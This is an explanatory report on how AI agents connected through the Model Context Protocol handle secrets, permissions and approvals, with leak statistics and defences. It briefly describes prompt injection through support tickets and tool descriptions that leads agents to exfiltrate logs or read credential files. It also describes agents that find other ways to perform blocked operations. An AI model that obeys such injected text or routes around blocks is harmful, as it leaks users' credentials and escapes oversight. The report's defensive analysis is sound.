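# Secrets, permissions and approvals in AI agents connected to external tools

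## What is a tool-connected AI agent, and what about it needs governing?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. A chatbot can explain how to look up a late order in a shop's database, but an agent connected to that database can look up the order itself and, with enough access, delete it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent by three features: it connects to a language model, over the network or on the same machine; it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and it has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a network service. Both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines meet this definition.

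Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard published in November 2024 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Developers used to rebuild a connector for each platform, but MCP lets one connector serve many assistants (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025, *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*). In November 2026 Anthropic said the MCP development kits were downloaded more than 700 million times a month, according to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？*. Agents' tool use has also shifted from reading information towards taking action. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in which tools that change the state of the world rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

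A tool-connected AI agent needs governing because it acts with someone else's authority. It uses a person's account, access tokens and database rights, so its requests look like that person's own to the systems that receive them.

### One tool call, from request to answer

Suppose that Dana, a developer, asks in her code editor which open issues mention the login bug. Her team keeps its issues on a code-hosting service. The editor is the host application, the program that a person uses and that connects to tools on the model's behalf. Each connection leads to an MCP server, a program that offers tools. A component inside the host, called the client, maintains the connection to each server. Dana's question leads to a tool call, which runs as follows.

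1. The host asks each server for its tools. The server returns a name for each tool, usually a description in plain language, and the arguments that the tool accepts.
2. The host sends the model three things, which Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, list as the host's own standing instructions, the list of tools, and the context, which includes Dana's question.
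3. The model's reply names a tool and its arguments: search the issues for "login bug". So far this is only text, and nothing has happened outside the model.
4. The host shows Dana an approval prompt, a dialog that holds the action until she allows or denies it. Some settings skip this step.
5. The client sends the call to the server, together with Dana's access token. The server checks the token and fetches the issues from the code-hosting service.
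6. The result travels back through the client to the host, and the host passes it to the model. The model's next reply is either an answer for Dana or another tool call, in which case the loop returns to step 4.

The model usually runs on its provider's computers, so whatever a tool returns in step 6 leaves Dana's machine. The host is the only thing between the model's text and a real effect, and it does little checking of its own. Li and Gao tested four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and found that when a model named a tool that no longer existed except in the conversation history, the host still tried to invoke it. They repeated each test five times per combination of host and model, which is enough to show that the fault exists, but not how often it would occur in daily use.

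### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's own machine. The host starts it as a process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. The MCP documentation, which Canale and Soulis quote, warns that such a server "runs with your user account permissions". The server's tools may only read a calendar, but the server itself can open any file Dana can, unless a sandbox (an enforced limit on what a process can reach) confines it.

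A remote server runs on somebody else's infrastructure, and the host reaches it over HTTP, the web's protocol. The server has no direct access to Dana's disk, but its operator sees every argument the agent sends and can change the server's behaviour without touching her machine. Remote calls are easier for an organisation to supervise centrally. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project that maintains the standard, explained in its release announcement that the version dated 28 July 2026 puts the method and tool names in each HTTP request's headers, so a network gateway can authorise or refuse a call without parsing its body.

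"Local" describes where the server runs and nothing else. A local server can hold the password to a database on another continent.

### A configuration file with three servers

A host reads the details of its servers from a configuration file. The example below is invented and uses placeholders in capitals instead of real values. It connects Dana's agent to her local files, the code-hosting service and her company's order database.

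```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "files": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/files-server", "/home/dana"]
    },
    "code-host": {
      "url": "ADDRESS-OF-THE-CODE-HOST-SERVER",
      "headers": { "Authorization": "Bearer DANAS-TOKEN" }
    },
    "database": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@example/database-server"],
      "env": {
        "DB_HOST": "orders-db",
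        "DB_USER": "admin",
        "DB_PASSWORD": "THE-PASSWORD"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

`mcpServers` holds the list of servers, and each entry begins with the host's label for the server. `command` is the program that the host starts for a local server. Here it is `npx`, which runs a package from npm, the public registry of JavaScript software, and downloads it first if the machine does not already have it. `args` are the arguments to that program. `-y` accepts the installation without prompting, and the next item names the package. In the first entry, the last item is the directory that the server will open to the agent. Neither package name includes a version number, so the file does not specify which release will run.

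For the remote server, `url` gives an address in place of a command, and `headers` holds text that the client attaches to each request. Here that text is a bearer token, which grants access to whoever holds it. `env` sets environment variables, which are named values that the host passes to a local process when it starts. The database server reads the account name and password from these variables.

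Dana uses the same three servers in her editor and in a terminal agent, a coding agent she runs from the command line. The two applications read their settings from different places, so she keeps two copies of the server entries. The locations Canale and Soulis list include `~/.cursor/mcp.json` for the editor Cursor and `~/.claude.json` for the terminal agent Claude Code. Her situation is common. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's survey of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 43% ran two or more AI coding environments.

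### Four things to govern

The file contains two secrets in plain text, the token and the database password. Anyone who obtains either copy of the file can use them without using the agent. The agent can read them too, because the `files` server gives it access to all of `/home/dana`, which contains both configuration files.

The `command` and `args` lines determine which programs run on Dana's machine, so anyone who changes them can run new code under her account. Canale and Soulis note that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists modifying an agent's configuration as an adversary technique.

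Permissions are harder to find. The file shows the directory, but the token's rights are set at the code-hosting service and the `admin` account's rights are set in the database. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the file alone whether the agent can delete a repository or drop a table, though the account name suggests it can drop a table.

The file does not include approvals. In the hosts that Li and Gao surveyed, the user had to confirm each tool call by default, but an "auto-run" mode turned off confirmation, either for every tool on every server or for tools that the user had picked. Each application keeps that choice in its own settings. Dana's editor may therefore require her approval for a database query that her terminal agent runs without it, even though both use the same server and password.

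Permissions define what an agent may do in general, while approvals cover whether it should take a particular action. A credential grants only the permission. For example, the `admin` account may be allowed to delete old orders, but whether it should delete these orders this afternoon is a separate decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes a similar distinction between access control, which governs the data a system may reach, and action control, which governs, at the moment of action, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. It presents these terms as its own working vocabulary, and no standard has adopted them, but the distinction explains why managing passwords well is not enough to govern an agent.

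### How harm comes about

Prompt injection is the attack most specific to agents. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user, because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text. In an example from Errico and colleagues, an attacker submits a customer-support ticket claiming that the agent must upload all the logs it can reach to an outside address to debug the problem. Attackers can also hide instructions in a tool's description, since the host forwards every description to the model. Li and Gao showed that a malicious description can steer a model into reading credential files even when the server contains no malicious code.

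Dana's three servers are dangerous in combination. Errico and colleagues use the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Dana's agent meets all three conditions if strangers can post issues on the code-hosting service. It could then read a stranger's issue, fetch a file or a table of orders, and post the contents in a public comment.

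An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. Errico and colleagues describe the helpful agent as an "inadvertent adversary" because it can expose a secret while debugging, or find another way to perform a blocked operation, while issuing well-formed calls and staying within the policies set for it. They distinguish this from an ordinary bug and from a misconfiguration, in which an operator grants a capability by accident. An `admin` account on a connection that Dana needs only for reading is a misconfiguration. It does damage only when something else goes wrong, but it then determines how much damage results.

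### Governance surface and governance burden

An agent's governance surface is everything about its connections that someone must know, decide or check to keep the agent within its authority. For Dana, this includes two configuration files, two secrets that are each stored twice, two third-party code packages, three sets of permissions in three different places, and the approval settings of two applications. The surface can grow without her deciding to expand it. Many applications also read configuration files inside a project, as Canale and Soulis point out, so a repository she downloads may add more servers. Their detection tool reads only the files in the user's profile, so it misses servers configured inside projects.

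Governance burden is the human work needed to manage this surface. Somebody has to edit two files to replace the database password, examine the new code in each release of either package, answer the prompts and read the records. Burden has no agreed measure, although the items in the surface can be counted. A count of prompts treats a minute of careful reading and a reflexive click as equal. Hours worked would capture the difference in time but not in attention, and hardly anybody records them. The choice of measure also affects how large the burden appears. With auto-run, the number of prompts falls to zero, but the checking then happens afterwards, if at all.

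### What the MCP specification requires on consent

The MCP standard recommends human approval but does not require it for ordinary tool calls. The current version is dated 28 July 2026. In *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, lead maintainers Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) set 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version.

The Model Context Protocol specification follows a convention of internet standards in which "MUST" in capitals marks a binding requirement and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. *Tools* (2026), its chapter on tool calls, states that a person who can refuse a tool call SHOULD always be involved. Applications SHOULD also show which tools the model can use, present confirmation prompts, display a tool's inputs before sending the call, and log the call for later audit. The chapter adds that the protocol does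 not mandate any particular way for users to interact with tools.

Servers MUST validate inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise their outputs. Clients MUST treat a tool's annotations, the optional labels that describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A host therefore cannot safely skip an approval prompt just because an unknown server has labelled its tool harmless.

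The overview of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification contains a stronger statement: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The November 2025 revision contains the same sentence, and the principle goes back to the first version, from 2024. But the "must" is in lower case, and under the overview's own rule such words are binding only in capitals. According to the overview, MCP also cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. On a strict reading, an application that never asks its user for consent still conforms to the standard, although it goes against a stated principle and several recommendations.

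Model Context Protocol (2025) used a capitalised MUST for one consent requirement, which covers connecting an application rather than calling a tool. It applies to MCP servers that are proxies, passing requests on to another company's service. If a user has already approved the proxy, a browser cookie can make that service skip its consent screen, and an attacker's application can collect the resulting authorisation. The specification therefore required proxy servers to obtain consent separately for each client application.

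The July 2026 version also changed how a server asks the user a question. The server may now respond to a call by requesting more input; the client collects the answer and sends the call again with the answer attached. In the release announcement, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, welcomed this as a way to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before acting. Anthropic made the feature generally available to individual subscribers of Claude and Claude Code in November 2026, ITmedia reported. The mechanism lets the people who know best what a tool can destroy write the question. But it is optional, and an attacker who controls a server will leave the question out, so the host's own prompt still has to cover that case.

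## How do credentials leak through agents' settings, and how often?

The two secrets in Dana's configuration file don't leak as long as the file stays on her machine and only her own programs read it. A secret leaks when a person or program writes it into a file and the file, or a copy of it, then reaches somebody who shouldn't have the secret. Agents' settings make both steps easy, because several programs write to them and developers often keep them in project folders that they later publish.

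### Keys typed into a file that is meant to be shared

A team that wants every member's agent to use the same servers can put the configuration file in the project and commit it to Git, the version-control system that records each change to the code. This is fine unless someone types a real key into the file. "These files are meant to be committed; the secret never should be", said Micha Rave, chief executive of the security company Hush Security, in Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files*.

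People often put API keys in settings files because they are following setup instructions. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the yearly report of a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, describes setup guides for popular MCP servers that show the API key as a command-line argument or as a value under `env`. Some guides for PostgreSQL databases put the user name and password in one connection string. When a developer replaces the placeholder with a real credential, the server works, but the file is no longer safe to share.

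For *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro collected the source code of 19,402 MCP servers. They found that 9,294 (48%) recommended storing credentials in a `.env` file, a plain-text list of environment variables. The usual alternative was to write the credentials into the JSON configuration. They consider both unsafe because each gathers many secrets in one readable file. But a `.env` file kept out of Git is less exposed than a key in a configuration file that the whole team commits, so the 48% measures how many servers recommend this kind of plain-text storage, not how many leak credentials.

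These files need secrets because most servers use a fixed key to log in to another service. Astrix, another security company, analysed more than 5,200 public repositories in 2025 and reported that 88% of MCP servers required credentials. More than half (53%) relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, which keep working until someone replaces them. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a sign-in method that can issue short-lived tokens with narrow rights.

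### Tokens and transcripts that others can read

A server can also write the secret to disk itself. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* describes a community-built server for the design tool Figma that accepts the user's token through a tool call and saves it to a file in the home directory. The save function requests read and write access for every account on the machine. A user setting called the umask normally removes some of these rights, but often leaves the file readable by everyone. If the file is also writable by everyone, an attacker can replace the token with their own, and the victim unknowingly saves confidential designs to the attacker's Figma account.

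Host applications had the same flaw. In tests from April 2025, Trail of Bits found that every account on a macOS machine could read Claude Desktop's configuration file and the conversation logs of Cursor and Windsurf. Logs contain secrets because people paste keys into the chat and rely on the model to pass them to a server. One wrapper program, Superargs, was designed to work this way. The key also stays in the conversation history, where a malicious server can take it.

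File permissions help on shared machines, but not against malware running under Dana's own account, which can read whatever she can. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malicious npm packages collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 compromised machines, and at least 3,760 of them were still valid. Each valid secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including tool caches and editor settings. However, 59% of the machines were automated build servers, so the sample doesn't represent developers' laptops.

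Agents add more places for those copies. In a November 2026 study of coding agents, the application security company Apiiro found that developers had committed secrets to GitHub in chat transcripts, in the memory files where agents keep notes between sessions, and in handoff and deployment notes. The study, which Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* quotes at length, mainly examined a less obvious way for credentials to leak.

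### Approvals that save the password

Suppose Dana's terminal agent, Claude Code, needs to count yesterday's orders and proposes a database command that contains the password. It asks for her approval and offers the option "Yes, and don't ask again", which spares her repeated prompts. If she selects it, Claude Code saves a standing approval in `.claude/settings.local.json`, a file in the project folder. The invented example below follows the format shown in GitLab's *How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*.

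```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm run build:*)",
      "Bash(PGPASSWORD=THE-PASSWORD psql -h orders-db -U admin -c 'select count(*) from orders')"
    ]
  }
}
```

`Bash` refers to the command shell. The rule for `npm run build` is a pattern that covers the command with any ending. The database rule is an exact command, which Claude Code has stored in full, including the password. This rule helps Dana little because it won't match a query for a different day. Claude Code will ask again, and if Dana chooses "don't ask again" again, it will store another copy of the password.

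iTnews reported that Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 models and attributed it to the Claude Code program rather than to either model. A better model might put fewer passwords into commands, but the program would still save any it did include.

When Claude Code first creates the settings file in a Git repository, it tries to keep the file private by adding its name to the user's global exclusion list, which tells Git on that computer to ignore it. According to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026), the exclusion fails when somebody clones the project onto another computer, when a folder becomes a repository only later, or when Git was already tracking the file. Agents sometimes took part in publishing the file. Apiiro traced 1,105 repositories whose settings file held a secret, and in 539 of them, a commit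 that listed Claude as co-author had changed the file.

Credentials also leak outside GitHub. Developers who publish packages to npm may include hidden folders by accident. In April 2026 the security company Lakera scanned about 46,500 npm packages and found the settings file in 428 of them, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). Thirty-three of the files, in 30 packages, contained credentials, which is about one in 13 of the settings files but fewer than one in a thousand of the packages scanned. GitGuardian found another 613 secrets in public images on Docker Hub, where developers distribute ready-to-run software. One token for the web-services company Cloudflare appeared in 559 versions of a single image.

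### Old versions that outlive the fix

Deleting a secret from a file doesn't delete it from Git, which keeps the earlier versions. Hush checked up to seven earlier revisions of each of 7,681 configurations that contained credentials. In 243 configurations, about 3%, someone had removed a secret from the current file but left it in an older commit. That figure doesn't include secrets that appear only in revisions older than those seven.

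Copies of the repository keep the secret too, even after the owner removes it from the original. Apiiro identified 211 public duplicates of the exposed projects. The exposure ends only when the owner revokes or replaces the credential at the service that issued it, and many owners don't. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

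### Four counts with four denominators

Four counts from 2026 give an idea of the scale, but they measure different things.

| Count | What it covered | What it found | Did the credentials work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian, March (GitGuardian) | MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub during 2025 | 24,008 unique secrets | 2,117 worked when detected |
| Hush, September (Help Net Security) | About 82,000 public configuration files | A literal credential in 12% of credential slots | Not tested |
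| Apiiro, November (iTnews) | 104,185 public copies of Claude Code's local settings file | 1,379 distinct secrets in 1,122 files | Not tested; one owner confirmed a live key |
| GitGuardian, November (Infobae) | The same settings file, as pushed to GitHub from January 2025 to 7 November 2026 | 31,088 distinct secrets in 23,276 repositories | 5,343 worked when detected |

GitGuardian's figure of 24,008 is often credited to others. *The State of MCP Security 2026* (Dumbris, 2026) attributes it to a scan by PipeLab, whose report came out at the end of April. GitGuardian had published both that number and the 2,117 valid credentials in March, from its own monitoring of public GitHub, so the two reports reflect a single measurement.

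The 2,117 valid credentials are 8.8% of the total, which is best read as a minimum for the share that worked. A scanner can confirm a key only if it is programmed to query the service that the key belongs to, and GitGuardian warns that a secret with no such check may still be dangerous. MCP configuration files account for fewer than one in a thousand of the 28.65 million new secrets that GitGuardian counted in public GitHub commits in 2025.

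### What Hush found in configuration files

Hush searched public GitHub repositories for the configuration filenames that major coding agents use. It counted files that could also hold other settings only if they declared an MCP server. It then recorded whether each credential slot, meaning an environment value or an authentication header, held a literal value, a reference to an environment variable or a secret manager, an instruction for the application to ask the user, a placeholder, or nothing. To tell secrets from ordinary text, Hush used the known credential formats of particular providers and Shannon entropy, a measure of how random a string looks.

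The 12% is a share of slots, not of files or developers. Since the total includes placeholders and empty fields, literals must make up more than 12% of the slots that hold anything usable. Hush didn't examine keys passed as command-line arguments, which GitGuardian found in official setup guides.

Hush calls its figures lower bounds because GitHub's code search covers only each repository's default branch, leaves out forks and limits the results of each query. These limits probably make the count of exposed credentials too low, but the percentage could be too high or too low if the files the search returned differ from those it missed.

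The findings on scope and expiry suggest how much damage a stolen credential could do:

- Among credentials whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database.
- Among those with a defined expiry policy, 80% did not expire by default.
- Of all the literal credentials, 24% were of types that are both broad in scope and non-expiring by design.

The 24% figure is the most useful of these because it covers every literal that Hush found. However, it is based on the type of each credential, not the rights that credential has. The file would look the same if the owner had revoked a key or restricted it at the provider.

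### What Apiiro found in saved approvals

Apiiro searched public GitHub from 1 to 3 November 2026 and found copies of Claude Code's local settings file in 103,617 repositories. About 1.1% of the copies contained at least one real secret. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. These included 379 database passwords and 122 service-role keys for Supabase, a hosted database platform. Apiiro also found 23 keys for Amazon Web Services and 43 SSH logins for public servers, some with the root password, which gives full control of the machine.

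Most of the files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected. One exposed the owner password for the cloud database of a medical-records app. Another, a database vendor, published a key with management access to its own cloud.

Apiiro also searched older versions of the file, saved agent transcripts, and the shared settings file that teams commit on purpose. This raised the total from 1,379 secrets to 2,539, in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) correctly reports the 1,160 additional secrets, but describes the 1,122 files as 1,122 secrets.

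Apiiro's counts are more certain than whether the credentials worked. As Menow's *Claude Code* points out, Apiiro classified values by their format and context and did not try to log in with them. Testing a stranger's password would have raised legal and ethical problems. One organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live. The study does not establish that anyone exploited the credentials.

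### What two common scanners missed

Many teams rely on secret scanners to catch such mistakes before publication. Apiiro ran two popular ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 (50%) and TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%). Their results overlapped on only 300 files, so running both would have caught 907 (81%) and missed 215.

Scanners mostly look for the formats of known keys, such as a provider's prefix followed by a long random string, but a database password typed into a command can be an ordinary word. A person can easily tell from `PGPASSWORD=` that a password follows, yet both tools missed most such cases. Similarly, 55% of the literal credentials in Hush's sample had no format that identified a vendor, and 31% were opaque tokens for companies' internal MCP servers.

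The test measured misses but not false alarms, which are often why teams loosen a scanner's rules. Apiiro also chose the 1,122 files by its own method, so the comparison leaves out any secret that all three approaches overlooked, and the true miss rate could be higher than 19%.

### Anthropic's reply, and GitGuardian's larger count

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, responded on the Hacker News forum. "Historically Claude Code has not done secret scrubbing", he wrote, adding that many good tools exist for this. His team planned to prototype some fixes, including basic secret scanning, though he said these might not solve the problem. He recommended scanning on GitHub and using auto mode, in which users no longer maintain lists of permitted commands. When a reader pointed out that the same exposure could occur in auto mode, he replied, "Yeah good catch". Users had been reporting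 the behaviour since August 2025.

Cherny also argued that, because Claude Code excludes the file from Git when it creates it, people must have created the exposed copies by hand and then committed them. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 occurrences and found every secret inside a rule with the exact form that the permission prompt writes, which is evidence against his claim. The form of a rule doesn't show who committed the file, but the gaps in the exclusion list explain how a file that Claude Code wrote could become public without anyone creating it by hand.

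GitGuardian's total of 31,088 is about 22 times Apiiro's 1,379, probably mainly because Apiiro's smaller figure covers what was visible over three days in November, while GitGuardian counted everything pushed over 22 months, including secrets that people later removed. Including Git history explains only part of the gap, since Apiiro's wider total of 2,539 included it and was still only a twelfth of GitGuardian's. Deleted repositories and different rules for what counts as a secret may account for some of the rest. Apiiro's count is more useful to a company that wants to know what an attacker could find today, while GitGuardian's is more useful for estimating how many credentials it may need to replace.

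GitGuardian's monthly count of leaks also fell from a peak of 12,535 in April 2026 to 959 in October. The company said it did not know what had changed and that Anthropic was the one to ask. A change in Claude Code could explain the fall, as could a change in how people use it, and whether the fall lasts would depend on which it was.

### What public counts leave out

All four counts cover public GitHub, but most agents work on private code, where secrets may be more common. GitGuardian found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of the public ones. These figures include secrets of every kind, not only those in agents' settings, and a secret in a private repository is exposed to colleagues and intruders rather than to everybody. Still, having no public repositories doesn't guarantee that an organisation's secrets are safe.

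The counts also don't measure how likely a particular user is to leak a secret. Apiiro's 1.1% covers only published settings files, and nobody has counted the private ones, so the rate among all Claude Code users is unknown. It is also unclear whether agents leak more than the people they assist. In 2025, GitGuardian found a leaked secret in 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code, against 1.5% of all public commits, but the gap had nearly closed by December. Leaks through saved approvals peaked four months later, so improvement in the code an agent writes is little evidence that the settings its host application saves are safe.

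All the companies behind these studies sell security products or services, and several recommend their own in the same publication, so they have a commercial reason to look for large numbers and present them dramatically. The basic finding is harder to dismiss, because two companies separately found secrets in the same file on public GitHub and Anthropic did not dispute that the secrets were there. There is no comparable confirmation for judgements that depend on each company's private methods, such as what counts as a real secret or a broad scope.

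## What keeps credentials out of files, model context and logs?

Scanners find a secret after somebody has written it in the wrong place. Other remedies are meant to keep secrets out of such places. A configuration file is one of these places, and the password to Dana's order database passes through several others each time her agent runs a query.

### One password, from storage to log

1. In storage, the password sits in the configuration file, where every program running under Dana's account can read it. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), a report by the identity company Okta, adds that common password-stealing malware searches the folders where these files lie, and that backups copy them.
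2. At process start, the host reads the file and passes the password to the database server as an environment variable. On Linux, other programs under the same account can normally read that variable through a special file under `/proc`. If the password is a command-line argument instead, a list of running processes shows it. In a container, the command `docker inspect` shows it.
3. In the tool call, the model requests a query and the server logs in, so the call itself contains no password. But if the agent bypasses the server and writes its own database command, the password appears in the model's output, in the approval prompt and perhaps in a saved approval.
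4. In the tool result, the server returns rows or an error message, which may include the whole connection string. The host passes either one to the model.
5. In the log, the host saves the conversation, and the model's provider may keep a copy too. The host also sends earlier results again with each new turn, so a single exposure repeats itself.

Credentials can reach the model's context through tool results, which are easy to overlook. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a task. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities they found, because agent frameworks feed whatever a script prints into the model's context. If a programmer prints a key to check a login, the key now goes to the model, when it would previously have appeared only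 on the programmer's screen.

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a real case in which an agent debugging an experiment listed the running processes, and one command line contained an Azure OpenAI key. The command referred to an environment variable, but somebody had also written the real key into it, to be used if the variable was empty.

### Taking the password out of the file

The simplest remedy is an environment reference. Dana replaces the password in the configuration file with something like `${DB_PASSWORD}` (the syntax differs between hosts), and the host fills in the value when it starts the server. She can now share the file safely, but the value itself is often still stored in plain text, in a shell start-up file or a `.env` file. Once the variable is set in her shell, every program she starts from that shell inherits it, so her terminal agent can print it with one command.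 Errico and colleagues therefore recommend running MCP servers in containers that inherit no environment variables from the host machine.

Under the Model Context Protocol specification, local servers SHOULD take their credentials from the environment and SHOULD NOT follow the specification's OAuth procedure, which is for servers reached over HTTP. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, criticises the many agent frameworks that guide developers to keep keys in unencrypted environment variables.

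Credential stores such as macOS Keychain and Windows Credential Manager replace the plain-text file. They encrypt secrets and release them to programs on request. A secrets manager does the same for an organisation over the network, and lets it replace a password in one place. A small launcher script can fetch Dana's password and start the database server with it. The password is still in the server's process while it runs, and an agent that can run the launcher's fetch command can also get the password. Some servers can't be set up this way; Winterford and colleagues found configurations that worked only with the credential in plain text.

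### Replacing fixed keys with tokens that expire

OAuth limits how long a stolen credential is useful. To see how common OAuth was, Winterford and colleagues examined the published definitions of third-party plugins for Microsoft Security Copilot, an assistant that queries other companies' security products.

| Method | What the assistant sends | What a thief gains | Share of plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
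| Basic authentication | User name and password, with every request | The whole account, which can't use multifactor authentication | 20% |
| API key | A long-lived key, with every request | Access until someone revokes the key, though often to less than the whole account | 75% |
| OAuth 2 | A short-lived token, obtained with a client ID and a client secret | Brief access, which the issuer can restrict to certain network addresses | 5% |

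The shares describe one Microsoft product in mid-2025, but Astrix later found that 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth, which suggests the wider market was not much better.

OAuth doesn't remove every lasting secret. In the Copilot arrangement, for example, the client secret stays on Microsoft's servers. A person who signs in through a browser has less to store. Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, offers a remote MCP server that accepts only OAuth, so the configuration file contains an address and no key. An unofficial local server for the same products gave passwords priority over access tokens, and access tokens priority over OAuth, if its `.env` file contained several kinds of credential.

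Local servers can use OAuth too. Auth0's local server signs the user in through a browser, keeps the credentials in the macOS Keychain and deletes them when the user signs out. Okta owns Auth0, so Okta's report is recommending the company's own product, but the design shows that a local server doesn't need a key in a file.

In the remote servers that Winterford and colleagues assessed, the agent had the same access as the user who authorised it. An administrator could not, for example, let agents edit wiki pages but deny them access to Jira tickets.

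### Brokers that add the credential outside the agent

A broker is a separate program that holds the credential and makes authenticated requests for the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a security design for healthcare agents that runs a broker in a second container beside each agent. The agent sends its request to an address on the same machine, and the broker adds the API key, forwards the request and returns the response. An intruder who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

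A broker protects a credential only if it runs somewhere the agent can't read, such as another account, container or machine. Dana's database server resembles a broker in that the model can query orders without receiving the password. But her agent could still read the password, because the server runs under the same account as the agent's shell and the `files` server can open the configuration file.

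In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a broker that also limits each request. The agent first asks permission for a specific action, such as sending requests to one path on one host. If the policy allows it, the agent receives a handle that works only in that session. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks its expiry date and quota, rejects repeated messages, compares the request with the permitted form, and only then adds the key.

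In the CapSeal test, scripted prompts tried to make the agent reveal an API key. The two comparison systems, which gave the agent the key directly, exposed it in every trial. CapSeal exposed it in none, because the agent never had the key. Since the trials were scripted, the 100% exposure rate doesn't estimate how often a real model would reveal a key. No system leaked a credential for SSH, the remote-login protocol, or allowed a request outside its permitted scope, so those results can't show whether CapSeal's extra restrictions helped. CapSeal's broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 to an SSH command, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

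Corvic, a company that sells a credential vault for agents, tested its own product in September 2026. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 16 probes had the expected result. Code in the agent's sandbox could call GitHub even though there was no token in its environment, its own request or 12 common credential locations. Three websites that send back whatever they receive got no token, so the vault had not attached it to requests for other hosts.

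One connection failed because the vault put a key in a request header, while the provider expected it in the web address. Nothing leaked, but a developer would have had to find the mistake without seeing the finished request. The test was small and did not cover redirects or a compromised destination. Redirects could matter because they send a request to a different host, and a compromised destination because it receives the real key and might repeat it in a response. CapSeal removes credentials from responses for this reason.

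The arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Where the credential remains | What a hijacked agent can do | Work it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment reference | The user's environment and the server's process | Read it, unless a sandbox prevents this | Setting the variable on each machine |
| Credential store | The store and the server's process | Read it if it can query the store or inspect the process | Writing launchers and managing access to the store |
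| OAuth | The program that holds the tokens | Use the access, and copy any token it can read | Registering applications and signing in again |
| Broker | The broker | Use the access but not copy the credential | Configuring each connection and protecting the broker |

### Four ways to find a secret in text

None of these arrangements helps when a secret turns up in a file or database row that the agent reads for other reasons. Redaction can help if the program recognises the secret. The program can then replace it on screen, in tool results before they reach the model, and in logs. Redacting only the logs does not keep a password from reaching the model's provider.

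Known-value matching searches for the actual secrets. It would catch Dana's password even if the password were an ordinary word such as `sunshine`, but it would also blank out that word in a customer's message. The redactor needs access to every secret it protects, and it misses copies in another form, such as a password split over two lines.

Most scanners look for provider patterns, the known formats of keys. This requires no list of secrets, but small errors in the patterns can make a scanner miss keys. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, Mishra (2026) tested a self-written scanner by generating keys from its rules and placing them in different surroundings. The detection rate was at least 99.76% in ten kinds of surroundings but fell to 52.33% when the key ended in a hyphen. The affected rules required a word boundary at the end of the key. In regular expressions,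 a word boundary falls between a letter, digit or underscore and any other character, so there is none between a hyphen and a quotation mark. Few real keys end in a hyphen; for one common token format, Mishra put the failure rate at one in 64. Gitleaks, another scanner, accepted only certain characters after a key, which led to complete misses in six of the nine credential types it could detect.

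Entropy tests flag strings with high Shannon entropy, which depends on how often each character occurs:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the string made up of character $i$, and $H$ is in bits per character. Take the invented key `q7Zp2LxV9sKd4TnB`. It has 16 characters, all different, so each has a share of 1/16:

$$H = 16 \times \tfrac{1}{16} \times \log_2 16 = 4$$

The password `sunshine` has eight characters. The letters s and n each appear twice, with a share of 1/4, and u, h, i and e each appear once, with a share of 1/8:

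$$H = 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times \log_2 4 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times \log_2 8 = 1 + 1.5 = 2.5$$

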